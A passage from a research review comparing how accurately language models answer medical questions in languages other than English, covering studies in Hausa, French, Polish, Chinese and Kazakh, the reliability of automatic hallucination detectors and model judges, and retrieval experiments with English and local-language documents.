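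The size of the drop also depends a little on the rater. Gabriel and colleagues described the local models as harmful on average in Hausa because their average score was −0.03, but their average from the second rater was +0.18. Both raters still found a wide gap between the local models and the frontier model.

The study's materials also have weaknesses. The sickle cell question about traditional remedies used the Yoruba word *agbo*, which seems to have confused the models. The paper's references to the national guidelines still have "VERIFY" notes in place of the edition and year, so readers cannot tell exactly which standard the raters applied.

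### Models fine-tuned for medicine

MedGemma and BioMistral, the two medical models in the Hausa study, did reasonably well in English, but in Hausa they did no better than general models of similar size, and often worse. Gabriel and colleagues hypothesize that the benefits of fine-tuning on English medical text did not carry over to Hausa, and that it may even have weakened the models' command of other languages. Testing this would require comparing each model before and after its medical training. The MedGemma version they used was also the smallest of the five models.

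A study in Rwanda found a similar failure in a much larger model. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions from community health workers and had senior local doctors rate the answers. Meditron-70B, a medical model, averaged 3.99 out of 5 in English, but its answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable.

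### French and Polish

The losses in French were far smaller. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 short cases in French, which two general practitioners translated into English. The same two practitioners scored each answer out of 18, with 3 points for the final diagnosis and 15 for the reasoning.

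Four of the five models scored higher in English. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.91 points lower in French, BioMistral 0.78, GPT-4-Turbo 0.49 and DeepSeek-R1 0.37. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would have lowered the English scores.

The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose loss of 0.08 points could easily be due to chance. But o3's median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, which left little room for a gap. Agreement between the two physicians on o3's answers was also very low (0.22 in English and 0.15 in French, where 1 is perfect), partly because the scores varied so little. o3 did lose 0.89 points in French on the cases that called for ruling out diagnoses step by step, but there were only 14 of these, too few to rely on.

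One scoring criterion, whether the medical knowledge a model adds to the case is correct, comes close to measuring hallucination. Only Llama and o3 scored detectably lower on it in French, by 0.17 and 0.06 points out of 3. The difference was clearer for alternative diagnoses, where GPT-4-Turbo earned the point in 78% of the English ratings and 65% of the French ones. Switching to French therefore seems to have made answers less complete more often than it made them false. The physicians also noticed subtle fabrications in the best models' answers, but the scale had no criterion for counting them.

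Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, found larger gaps in Polish. They gave six models 30 cases, most or all based on real patients, and asked for three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the tests needed to confirm it. Two physicians scored the answers out of 24 and agreed almost perfectly (0.97). A third physician settled the 18 largest disagreements.

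| Model | English | Polish | Loss in Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2 | 19.3 | none |
| Bielik (11B, built for Polish) | 11.4 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 12.3 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Meditron3-70B | 14.9 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.4 | about 10.7 | 6.7 |

As in French, most of the gap was in the reasoning and the choice of tests. Qwen2.5 lost more than a quarter of the possible points in Polish, but its final diagnosis was right in 75% of cases, compared with 80% in English, so grading only the diagnosis would have missed most of the loss.

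The Polish study had only 30 cases, so the margin of error on GPT-5's gap is about 2 points either way. The largest French gap would be 1.2 points on the same 24-point scale, which is too small for the Polish study to have detected. GPT-5 also gave the right final diagnosis less often in Polish (90% against 97%), a difference of about two cases.

### English and Chinese

Chatbots answer simple health questions almost as accurately in Chinese as in English. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 chatbots 150 yes/no questions, such as whether cranberries prevent urinary tract infections. Two bilingual clinical experts judged 95.3% of the English answers and 93.8% of the Chinese ones correct, and language had no significant effect. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, and yes/no questions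 don't require the reasoning that was worse in French and Polish. At least six of the chatbots could search the web, so the results partly reflect what they found online in each language.

Which language gets better answers sometimes depends on the model. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 three times in each language how much fluid to use to flush a dose of epinephrine into a newborn's bloodstream. ChatGPT was right all three times in English but wrong twice in Chinese. DeepSeek was wrong all three times in English and right all three times in Chinese.

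Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that each model does better in the language that dominated its training. The example is striking because someone might need the answer, a dose-related number, in an emergency, but it is only one question. The rest of their English and Chinese exams contained different questions, so the overall scores cannot show whether they are right.

Other studies weakly support the idea that which language gets better answers varies. In Hong Kong, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.21 out of 5 for usefulness in Chinese and 3.99 in English, on questions that patients had originally written in Chinese. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* checked chatbots' advice for people with diabetes against an international guideline on fasting. ChatGPT scored higher in Arabic (1.72 against 1.54 out of 2) and Gemini in English (1.74 against 1.52). The study had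 276 answers across three chatbots and two languages, so differences this small could be due to chance. The more important result for patients may be that 11% of the answers conflicted with the guideline or were unsafe.

### Attempts to improve the answers

Two of these studies also tried to improve the answers in both languages. In the Hong Kong study, An and colleagues prompted Gemini to act as a health information provider, avoid diagnosis and flag urgent symptoms. Its usefulness score rose by 0.69 points in English and 0.45 in Chinese, reaching almost the same level in both. The gain in Chinese may be smaller only because there was less left to improve. Both gains are probably larger than they would be on new questions, since the team designed the prompt after studying the errors on the same 25 questions. Only two of the original answers were unsafe, both in English, so the experiment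 provides little evidence on whether the prompt's effect on safety transfers between languages.

Wu and colleagues asked the chatbots to reason step by step through the yes/no questions they had got wrong. This corrected 41 of 78 errors in English (53%) and 46 of 102 in Chinese (45%). These percentages can't be used to compare gains between the languages, because the team didn't retry the questions that the chatbots had got right, some of which might have gone wrong the second time. The team also didn't repeat the failed questions without asking for reasoning, which would probably have corrected some errors by chance.

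An "expert" prompt, tested on every question, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in English and 2.0 in Chinese. The prompt told chatbots they could say they did not know, and the raters marked that as wrong, so part of the fall may come from admissions of uncertainty rather than false answers.

### Does a stronger model close the gap?

The studies differ widely in how much scores drop in languages other than English. The table gives each study's smallest and largest drop as a share of its scoring range.

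| Study | Language | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | Hausa | 8% (frontier model) | 72% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | Polish | 0% (GPT-5) | 28% (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Bazoge and colleagues | French | 0.4% (o3) | 5% (Llama 3.1 405B) |

The scales measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but a leading proprietary model had the smallest loss in each study. *HealMed* found the same pattern on open questions, though it used a model to judge the answers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same in the lower-resource languages, while all eight open or medical models scored lower.

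A model's strength in English is nevertheless a poor predictor of how well it does in other languages. In the Hausa study, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B tied in English but scored a full point apart in Hausa. In the Polish study, Qwen2.5-72B was second only to GPT-5 in English but lost the most in Polish, while Bielik, the weakest model in English, lost almost nothing. Training on Polish text would explain Bielik's result better than general ability does. Training language could also explain why BioMistral lost less than one point out of 18 in French but could not produce recognizable Hausa. None of these studies measured how much text in each language the models were trained on.

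A single frontier model gave three fully correct answers in Hausa, which shows that at least those three tuberculosis questions were understandable and that the language did not prevent a model from answering them. These answers cannot show whether frontier models in general are safe in Hausa, or why the local models failed.

The Rwandan study partly fills that gap, because it tested several large models in another African language. Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored an average of only 0.15 points out of 5 lower in Kinyarwanda. The doctors rated different random samples of questions in the two languages, 105 of them in Kinyarwanda, so differences between the questions may explain some of that small drop. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek, because it includes the model in the Kinyarwanda ratings but leaves it out of the cost comparison on the grounds that it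 can't work in the language.

Gabriel and colleagues blame the "deployment tier", meaning the class of model that people can run locally. But their local models differ from the frontier model in size, training data and numerical precision, and each difference would call for a different remedy. Running the same model at full precision on a more powerful computer would fix the failures if quantisation (reduced numerical precision) caused them, but not if the models had seen too little Hausa. Comparing one local model at both precisions, on the same 12 questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

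## Large automatic surveys of hallucination by language, and how far their scoring can be trusted

Two people scored all 128 answers in the Hausa study. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 models on 51,133 questions in 30 languages, which produced far too many answers for people to read. Surveys on this scale use software to score the answers, either a trained detector or a model judge.

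These surveys mostly test general knowledge rather than medicine, and they measure base error rates, not how much factuality methods reduce them. The reliability of their scoring still matters for factuality methods, because many studies use the same kinds of software to measure improvement.

### From flagged words to a hallucination rate

ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write one or two questions about each of 25,685 Wikipedia articles, in the article's own language. The models answered in free text without seeing the article. A detector then compared each answer with the article's introduction and flagged the tokens it classed as false. The detector was a version of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on about 30,000 machine-translated passages containing deliberately inserted errors.

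Such a detector misses some false tokens and flags some true ones, so the raw count needs correcting. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged tokens that are really false. Recall, $R$, is the share of false tokens that the detector flags. If it flags $D$ tokens out of $N$, then

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{P \times D}{R \times N}$$

Suppose a team tests a detector on 10,000 tokens, of which 4,000 are false. The detector flags 3,200 of the false tokens and 600 of the true ones, so its precision is 3,200/3,800, or 0.842, and its recall is 0.80. The team then runs it on 10,000 tokens of real answers, and it flags 1,350. At that precision, about 1,137 of those flags should be correct. They should make up 80% of all the false tokens, so the estimated total is 1,137/0.80, or about 1,421. The corrected rate is 14.2%, compared with a raw rate of 13.5%.

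To measure precision and recall in each language, ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write passages and insert errors in known places. In five of the languages, people also marked the errors.

### Two surveys with different answers

The 30-language study found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and how much text it has online, measured by its share of a large web crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8% of tokens, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total but not a higher proportion.

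Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found by contrast that hallucination rates varied sharply between languages. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, has error data for 215 languages, but they tested models in only four. The table gives the share of tokens that their detector flagged.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3% | 9% | 17% | 36% |
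| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 3% | 8% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 2% | 5% | 7% | 15% |

The two surveys contradict each other less than it seems, because German is the only language in both. The 30-language study didn't cover English, Danish or Icelandic. It also dropped Hausa, Amharic and Tamil because even the best proprietary models wrote them too poorly to produce the test passages. Its finding of no correlation applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well, which may be the languages least harmed by a shortage of text.

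The tasks differ too. In MultiWikiQHalluA, the model receives a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer word for word, and anything the passage doesn't support counts as a hallucination. High hallucination rates in Icelandic may therefore reflect poor reading of Icelandic rather than missing knowledge. The answers are also short, so one wrong date can make up a fifth of a five-word answer, compared with a hundredth of a 100-word one.

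With long free-text answers, by contrast, a model can keep its hallucination rate low by saying little. ul Islam and colleagues checked whether statements were correct but not whether the answer covered what the user needed to know. They also read 60 German and Arabic answers from one model and found repeated words or sentences in 10% of them. Such repetition can add tokens without adding claims.

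Model size is a less likely explanation. The 30-language study used only models with up to 9 billion parameters, but in MultiWikiQHalluA, Icelandic is the worst language for every model, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Detector errors may explain more of the differences between languages. Thoresen and Smart report rates that are not corrected for such errors. They warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages, and they note that words in these languages are split into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If their detector wrongly flagged 15% of true Icelandic tokens, a model that made no errors would only match the best Icelandic score in the table. They report detector accuracy of about 90% in both Danish and German but give no figure for Icelandic, so the gap between Danish and German is somewhat more credible than the gap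 between Icelandic and the rest.

### What the correction can and cannot fix

The 30-language study corrected its hallucination rates for detector errors, but this correction is largely why Hebrew ranks highest. The detector's recall was only 33% in Hebrew, against 69% in Sindhi, with precision of about 82% in both. The formula therefore multiplies the Hebrew count by about 2.5 and the Sindhi count by about 1.2. Dividing the corrected rates by these factors shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens. The correction thus widened the gap between the two languages from less than 2 points to 11.

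The larger gap could still be real if the detector misses the same share of errors in real Hebrew answers as it did in GPT-4's test passages. But any mistake in the Hebrew recall figure directly affects the result. Similar mistakes scattered across 30 languages would also tend to hide any correlation with the amount of online text.

To justify using GPT-4's error labels, ul Islam and colleagues compared the hallucination rates estimated from them with those estimated from human labels, for three models in five languages. The two sets of rates correlated strongly (0.83). However, both start from the same counts of flagged tokens and differ only in the factor applied to each language, so they would correlate to some extent even if GPT-4's labels were poor. Despite this correlation, GPT-4's labels make the German rates about a third higher than the human labels do, and the Arabic rates about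 a tenth lower.

A more basic problem with the formula is that precision depends on how common errors are. In the worked example, 40% of the test tokens were false. Suppose that only 5% of the tokens in the real answers are false, or 500 out of 10,000. The same detector flags 400 of those and 950 of the 9,500 true tokens. The total is 1,350 flags, as before, but most of them are now wrong. The formula gives a corrected rate of 14.2%, almost three times the true rate of 5%.

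Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It replaces precision with specificity, $S$, the share of true items that the detector leaves unflagged. If $f$ is the flagged share, then

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{f + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

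In the example, $S$ is 0.90, so the estimate is $(0.135 + 0.90 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 - 1)$, which is 0.05, the true rate. The formula works no matter how common errors are, as long as recall and specificity are the same on the test and the real answers. Because ul Islam and colleagues deliberately used test passages full of errors, their rates may well be too high. Precision and recall alone aren't enough to work out by how much, and the amount probably differs by language.

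### FActScore and short Wikipedia articles

Detectors that flag hallucinated tokens need training data in each language. FActScore, a widely used alternative, needs only a language model and a reference text. The model splits an answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and checks every claim against the reference. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports.

Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes." It contains three claims, about the place, the year and the prizes. She won two prizes, so a full biography supports two of the three claims and the score is 67%. If the reference is a short article that omits her birthplace, the same answer scores 33%, because a claim missing from the article counts against the model just as a false one does.

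This became a practical problem in 2024, when two teams extended FActScore beyond English. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies in nine languages, translated them into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. To test the translation step, they took English biographies that people had already fact-checked, translated them into each language and back, and then scored them. The average scores changed by at most 4 points, which is reassuring, although text translated from English is probably easier to translate back than text a model wrote directly in Bengali.

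Changing the reference reduced scoring accuracy far more. When Shafayat and colleagues replaced English Wikipedia with translated articles from other editions, the scoring error stayed fairly small with French, Spanish and German articles but grew with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. The error rose steadily as the articles got shorter. Combining articles from several languages into one reference reduced it.

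*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) showed how much this choice affects comparisons between languages. Six models wrote biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. The table gives the average FActScore for prompts in the target language.

| Languages | Checked against English Wikipedia | Checked against the language's own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
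| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource, such as Arabic and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The two English figures differ slightly even though they use the same prompt and reference, so differences of a point or two mean little. For high-resource languages, the gap from English is 2.5 points with one reference and 11.8 with the other. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from the choice of encyclopedia, not from models hallucinating far more in languages such as Spanish or Chinese. Low-resource languages trail English by about 25 points with either reference, so short articles can't be the main cause of their gap.

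English Wikipedia is not a neutral reference either. It suits the people in this study, who are disproportionately American, but many local politicians have no English article. Similarly, a medical answer that follows Nigeria's treatment guidelines could count as unsupported if the reference is an American textbook.

FActScore also depends on the model that does the checking. When Chataigner and colleagues scored English Wikipedia articles against themselves, the results typically fell between 90% and 100%, even though every claim was in the reference. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) found that models judged claims better after translation into English in every language tested except Thai. This supports translating claims before checking them.

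### Detection in Hindi, and in summaries

*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models could classify errors in the same kinds of text in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. GPT-4o inserted one error into each correct answer or dialogue summary, and native speakers checked the edited texts. The models saw both versions and had to say whether the error was a wrong name or other entity, a wrong relation between entities, or an invented statement.

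Every model was most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi, with a gap of 7 to 9 points on question answering. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 88.6% in English and 81.2% in Hindi, and Mistral-7B, the worst, scored 65.5% and 56.7%. The type of text mattered about as much as the language. In English, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower on summaries than on answers, and GPT-4o scored 71.6% on Hindi summaries.

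Errors in summaries are harder to locate because they can spread through a longer passage. Invented statements were the hardest type to identify in every language. In Hindi summaries, GPT-4o identified 82% of wrong entities but only 60% of invented statements. This matters for medicine because a discharge summary is harder to check than a short answer such as a drug name.

The Hindi data contain fewer relation errors, because inserting them often broke the grammar and the annotators rejected the result. Accuracy fell for each type of error, so the different mix of errors doesn't explain the lower scores. The task is easier than real detection because the model is given a correct version to compare with, but also harder because a model can notice an error and still name the wrong type. These accuracies therefore can't be used in the correction formulas above. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage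 in recognizing errors it had inserted itself.

### Model judges outside English

If model judges are less accurate in Hindi, they may also give different verdicts on the same answer in different languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested this with parallel texts in 25 languages and five judges, including GPT-4o. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters, and was lowest in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

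The average kappa makes the judges look less consistent than they were. Fu and Liu gave them only correct answers, so a good judge should accept everything. Kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, as with the harm labels in the Hausa study. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers in one reading test and had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results on maths problems are more worrying, because it rejected 15% of the correct answers and its verdicts in different languages agreed only about 80% of the time.

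Because every answer was correct, the study can't show how often a judge accepts a false answer, which is the more dangerous mistake when checking for hallucinations. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers, cites relevant evidence from a test of GPT-4 in nine languages. Where human opinions differed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. A judge with that bias would make models look safer in Amharic than they are.

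The review also found that 23 of the 33 papers compared their judge with human or known labels in at least one language, though some did so only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those used the judge on text in low-resource languages. *HealMed* has a milder form of the same problem, since its experts didn't check the judge in Swahili or Zulu.

Changing the scoring program can reverse a result. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, scored chatbot replies in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin with two programs, both meant to measure consistency with a reference reply. On one set of Hindi conversations, GPT-4o scored 99.9 out of 100 with one program and 8.1 with the other. Casual conversation has many acceptable replies, so neither score is a good measure of how often GPT-4o states something false.

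### When software scores a method's gain

Suppose a judge has the same recall and specificity whether or not the model uses a factuality method. Its false alarms then cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, and what remains is

$$\text{scored gain} = (R + S - 1) \times \text{true gain}$$

The factor $R + S - 1$ is Youden's index, $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If a method removes 10 points of error in both English and Hausa, and $J$ is 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Hausa, the measured gains are 8 and 4 points. The method seems half as effective in Hausa only because the judge is less accurate there. Random labelling mistakes can also make a probe look worse, because they pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5.

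A factuality method can also change how accurately the judge scores answers. Retrieval may add quotations that the judge accepts too readily, and a cautionary prompt may add hedges that it marks down. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be when the two sets of answers come from different models. On English biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers ($J$ of 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (0.38). Correcting both scores with the same recall and specificity increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points.

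Separate corrections removed the bias towards the wrong answer but left a margin of error of more than 50 points either way. Fiedler correctly found Gemma ahead only with a different approach, which relies mainly on human labels when the judge is poor, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

A study that compares gains in two languages needs to measure the judge's accuracy in four settings, with and without the method in each language. Suppose that half the answers in a setting are false, people label 200 answers, and the judge scores an unlimited number of others. Under the formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues' paper, the margin of error for the error rate is about 3 percentage points either way if the judge correctly classifies 95% of both true and false answers. If it correctly classifies 70% of false answers and 90% of true ones, the margin is about 9 points. The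 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points.

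## Retrieval experiments: giving the model medical sources in English or in the user's language

Researchers can directly test whether the gains from retrieval carry over between languages. They ask a model parallel exam questions in each language, with and without documents, and compare the gains. They score the answers against an answer key, so the weaknesses of model judges don't affect the result.

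### How a change of language can break retrieval

A typical retrieval system works in four steps, and each can fail when the language changes:

1. The system turns the question into a search query, sometimes translating it. A translation error, like the earlier "basophils" for basal cells, sends the search after the wrong subject.
2. It searches a collection of documents. Keyword search looks for shared words, so a Japanese query matches almost nothing in English text. Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It works across languages only if the embedding model gives similar numbers to texts that mean the same thing in both.
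3. A second model, called a reranker, puts the best candidates in order and passes on the top few. It may prefer some languages to others.
4. The language model reads those documents and answers. It may misread them, ignore them or answer in their language instead of the user's.

Studies of general-purpose systems have found problems at the last two steps. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the query, regardless of relevance. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models often cited irrelevant English documents over relevant ones in other languages. However, *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) cautions that structural factors can dominate measurements of such preferences. For example, English documents may fill a ranking partly because more of the useful documents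 are in English.

Answers in the wrong language are easier to prevent. In *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) gave Command-R, a multilingual model, English documents and English instructions. It answered only 42% to 54% of French, Korean and Russian questions in the right language. When they translated the instructions and named the language to answer in, the rate rose to at least 96%.

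### English documents, questions in six languages

Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) report the most direct medical test in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*. They used 125 questions from CasiMedicos, a collection of Spanish exam questions for doctors entering specialist training. The questions already existed in English, French and Italian, and the team added Basque and Kazakh versions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated and native speakers revised.

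Nine models with 8 to 72 billion parameters answered every question without documents and then with up to ten documents from a web search. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the ten search queries for each question. The table shows average accuracy without documents and the gain from each kind of web evidence.

| Question language | Accuracy without documents | Gain from English documents | Gain from documents in the question's language | Gain from half of each |
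|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 3.3 | – | – |
| Spanish | 69.4% | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| French | 70.0% | 8.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Italian | 69.2% | 8.4 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Basque | 55.6% | 12.6 | 4.4 | 20.4 |
| Kazakh | 54.4% | 12.5 | −6.2 | 21.3 |

English documents helped more in each of the other five languages than in English. This also holds for the share of errors removed, which was 12% in English and 26% to 28% in the other languages. Retrieval didn't make accuracy equal across languages, though. With English documents, models got 68.2% of questions right in Basque, which is less than they got in English with no documents.

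The gains in Basque and Kazakh seem to be larger mostly because models start with lower accuracy in those languages. In the ten cases where a model started between 60% and 66% accuracy in a language, English documents added an average of 10 points in English (two cases) and about 9 in Basque and Kazakh (three cases). Llama 3.1 70B, which was nearly as accurate in Basque and Kazakh as in English without documents, gained no more in those languages than in English. A document therefore appears to help a model that lacks the answer about as much in Basque as in English, but there are too few cases to be sure.

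Some of the benefit may come from giving the model relevant English text, which doesn't require a search. Yeginbergen and colleagues also replaced the web pages with English text that a language model had written in reply to the same search queries. This text added nothing on average in English, but it added 10.7 points in Basque and 9.8 in Kazakh, most of what the web search achieved. A likely explanation is that models learned some medical facts in English that they fail to use when the question is in Basque, and that a few paragraphs of relevant English help them use those facts.

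A curated English collection of PubMed papers, textbooks and encyclopedia articles helped less than web search, adding 2.8 points in English, 8.3 in Basque and 8.1 in Kazakh. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that web search finds pages that answer the query directly, whereas the curated collection tends to return documents on the same general topic.

### Documents in the question's language

Basque and Kazakh documents helped much less than English ones, partly because so few exist in Basque and Kazakh. When the team searched with Google, 55% of the Basque queries and 31% of the Kazakh ones found nothing, while English queries always found something. The other search service, from Cohere, which supplied the results in the table, found nothing for 18% of Basque queries and 22% of Kazakh ones.

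The shortage extends to larger languages. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, collected Wikipedia's medical articles and found 81 million words in English, 20 million in Spanish and 15 million in Italian. Spanish and Italian documents still improved results on the exam questions about three quarters as much as English documents did, so 15 million words may be enough for most exam topics.

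The table's 6-point loss in Kazakh is based on the nine results the paper lists with Kazakh documents. These average 48.2%, although the paper prints an average of 40.4%. The entire loss comes from the four Qwen models, which fell by an average of 16 points, while the other five rose by about 2. With Google's results instead of Cohere's, the nine models gained an average of 1.7 points. Kazakh documents therefore don't reliably reduce accuracy, but something in the Cohere results seems to have reduced it for the Qwen models.

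Giving models half the documents in English and half in the question's language worked best in Basque and Kazakh. Accuracy reached 76.0% in Basque and 75.7% in Kazakh, about the same as the 76.0% that models reached in English with English documents. In Spanish, French and Italian, the mixture did slightly worse than English documents alone.

Mixing Kazakh and English documents gave the paper's most useful result for speakers of low-resource languages, and also its strangest. Qwen2.5-72B got 57.6% right in Kazakh without documents, 41.6% with Kazakh documents, 69.6% with English ones and 83.2% with a mixture. It is unclear why Kazakh documents lowered accuracy on their own but raised it by about 14 points when they replaced half of the English ones. The Kazakh text may help the model connect Kazakh medical terms with their English equivalents, but the study doesn't test this. Mixing also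 helped with Google's results and with model-written text, where accuracy with both languages was 70% to 73%. All these runs used the same 125 questions, so testing other questions would be more useful than testing another search engine.

Doctors publish their commentary on the exam online in Spanish, so a web search could also have found the answers, which would have favoured Spanish documents. But Spanish documents helped with Spanish questions no more than Italian documents helped with Italian ones, so searches probably didn't find the answers often.

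### Chance, and the claim about the largest models

Each question is worth 0.8 points. For a model that gets 75% right, the standard error of one result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{125}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 points. The gain in English, at 3.3 points, amounts to about four questions per model. Averaging over nine models reduces the noise, but by less than nine separate exams would, because every model answered the same questions. The contrast between languages is on firmer ground. Seven of the nine models gained more in Basque than in English, and eight gained more in Kazakh.

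The paper's significance test can't be right as described. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for every comparison with the no-document baseline, but Llama 3.1 70B had the same score in Kazakh with and without English web documents, and Qwen2.5-72B in English went from 105 correct answers to 103. The test the paper names would give a p-value of about 0.7 for a difference of two questions. At these accuracies, a p-value below 0.001 requires a difference of nearly 20 points.

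Yeginbergen and colleagues also state that retrieval lowers accuracy by 2.4% on average in models with 70 billion or more parameters. But in their results, English web documents raised accuracy across the six languages from 77.1% to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.9% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. Of the twelve individual results, seven went up, three stayed the same and two went down. On three other sets of English medical questions, web documents raised both models' scores by 1.7 to 6.0 points.

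Scores did fall when the documents were in the question's language, by 1.8 points for Llama and 4.3 for Qwen, averaged over the five languages other than English. The 2.4% may combine several kinds of evidence, but it isn't a reason to avoid giving a large model English documents.

Retrieval helped stronger models less. English web documents added 14.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B across the six languages, but only 1.7 for the 70B Llama model. The three models that did best in English without documents scored 1.6 to 4.8 points lower in English with them, though each of these drops could be due to chance.

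### Documents that crowd out what a model knows

Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute such losses to conflict between the retrieved text and the model's own knowledge, where the document supports one answer and the model would have given another without it. Their experiment can't distinguish this from distraction by useless documents, and the best evidence on that question comes from English.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) had 18 medical experts check every stage of a standard retrieval system on 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share barely changed, from 39.5% to 38.5%.

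The experts had also listed the facts that each answer needed. When the search failed to find support for a fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, down from 46.7% without retrieval. It left out some facts that it had included without retrieval, because the documents didn't mention them. This can happen even when no document contradicts the model. Contradictions between documents seem to make answers worse. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that five models' answers to health questions moved further from the reference answers when the retrieved documents disagreed.

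Kim and colleagues then improved the queries and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. On five sets of exam questions, all nine models did better with this system than with the standard one. The gain over no retrieval was smaller for stronger models, and the two strongest gained nothing. That matches the exam results in six languages. A model that gains little from retrieval in English may still gain a lot in Kazakh, so a hospital in Almaty that relied on an English test could reject a method that would help its patients.

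An earlier study of the same 125 exam questions shows how much the results depend on the quality of the documents. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) tested four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters in English, Spanish, French and Italian, using only the curated English collection. Of 64 comparisons with and without retrieval, three or five were statistically significant (the paper gives both numbers). In one of these, LLaMA-2's score in Spanish rose from 18.4%, no better than guessing, to 36.0%.

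After fine-tuning on other questions from the exam, the four models averaged 57.7% without retrieval, 55.4% with seven passages and 54.4% with up to 32. But Mistral, the best of them in English, went from 68.0% to 94.4% when Alonso and colleagues gave it the doctors' own explanations instead, and still scored 88.0% when they hid the phrases that gave away the answer. A search could not be expected to find such text, because the doctors wrote it to explain those exact questions. Still, the result shows that even small models can use good evidence, and that the weak point was finding it.

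### When the search itself has to cross languages

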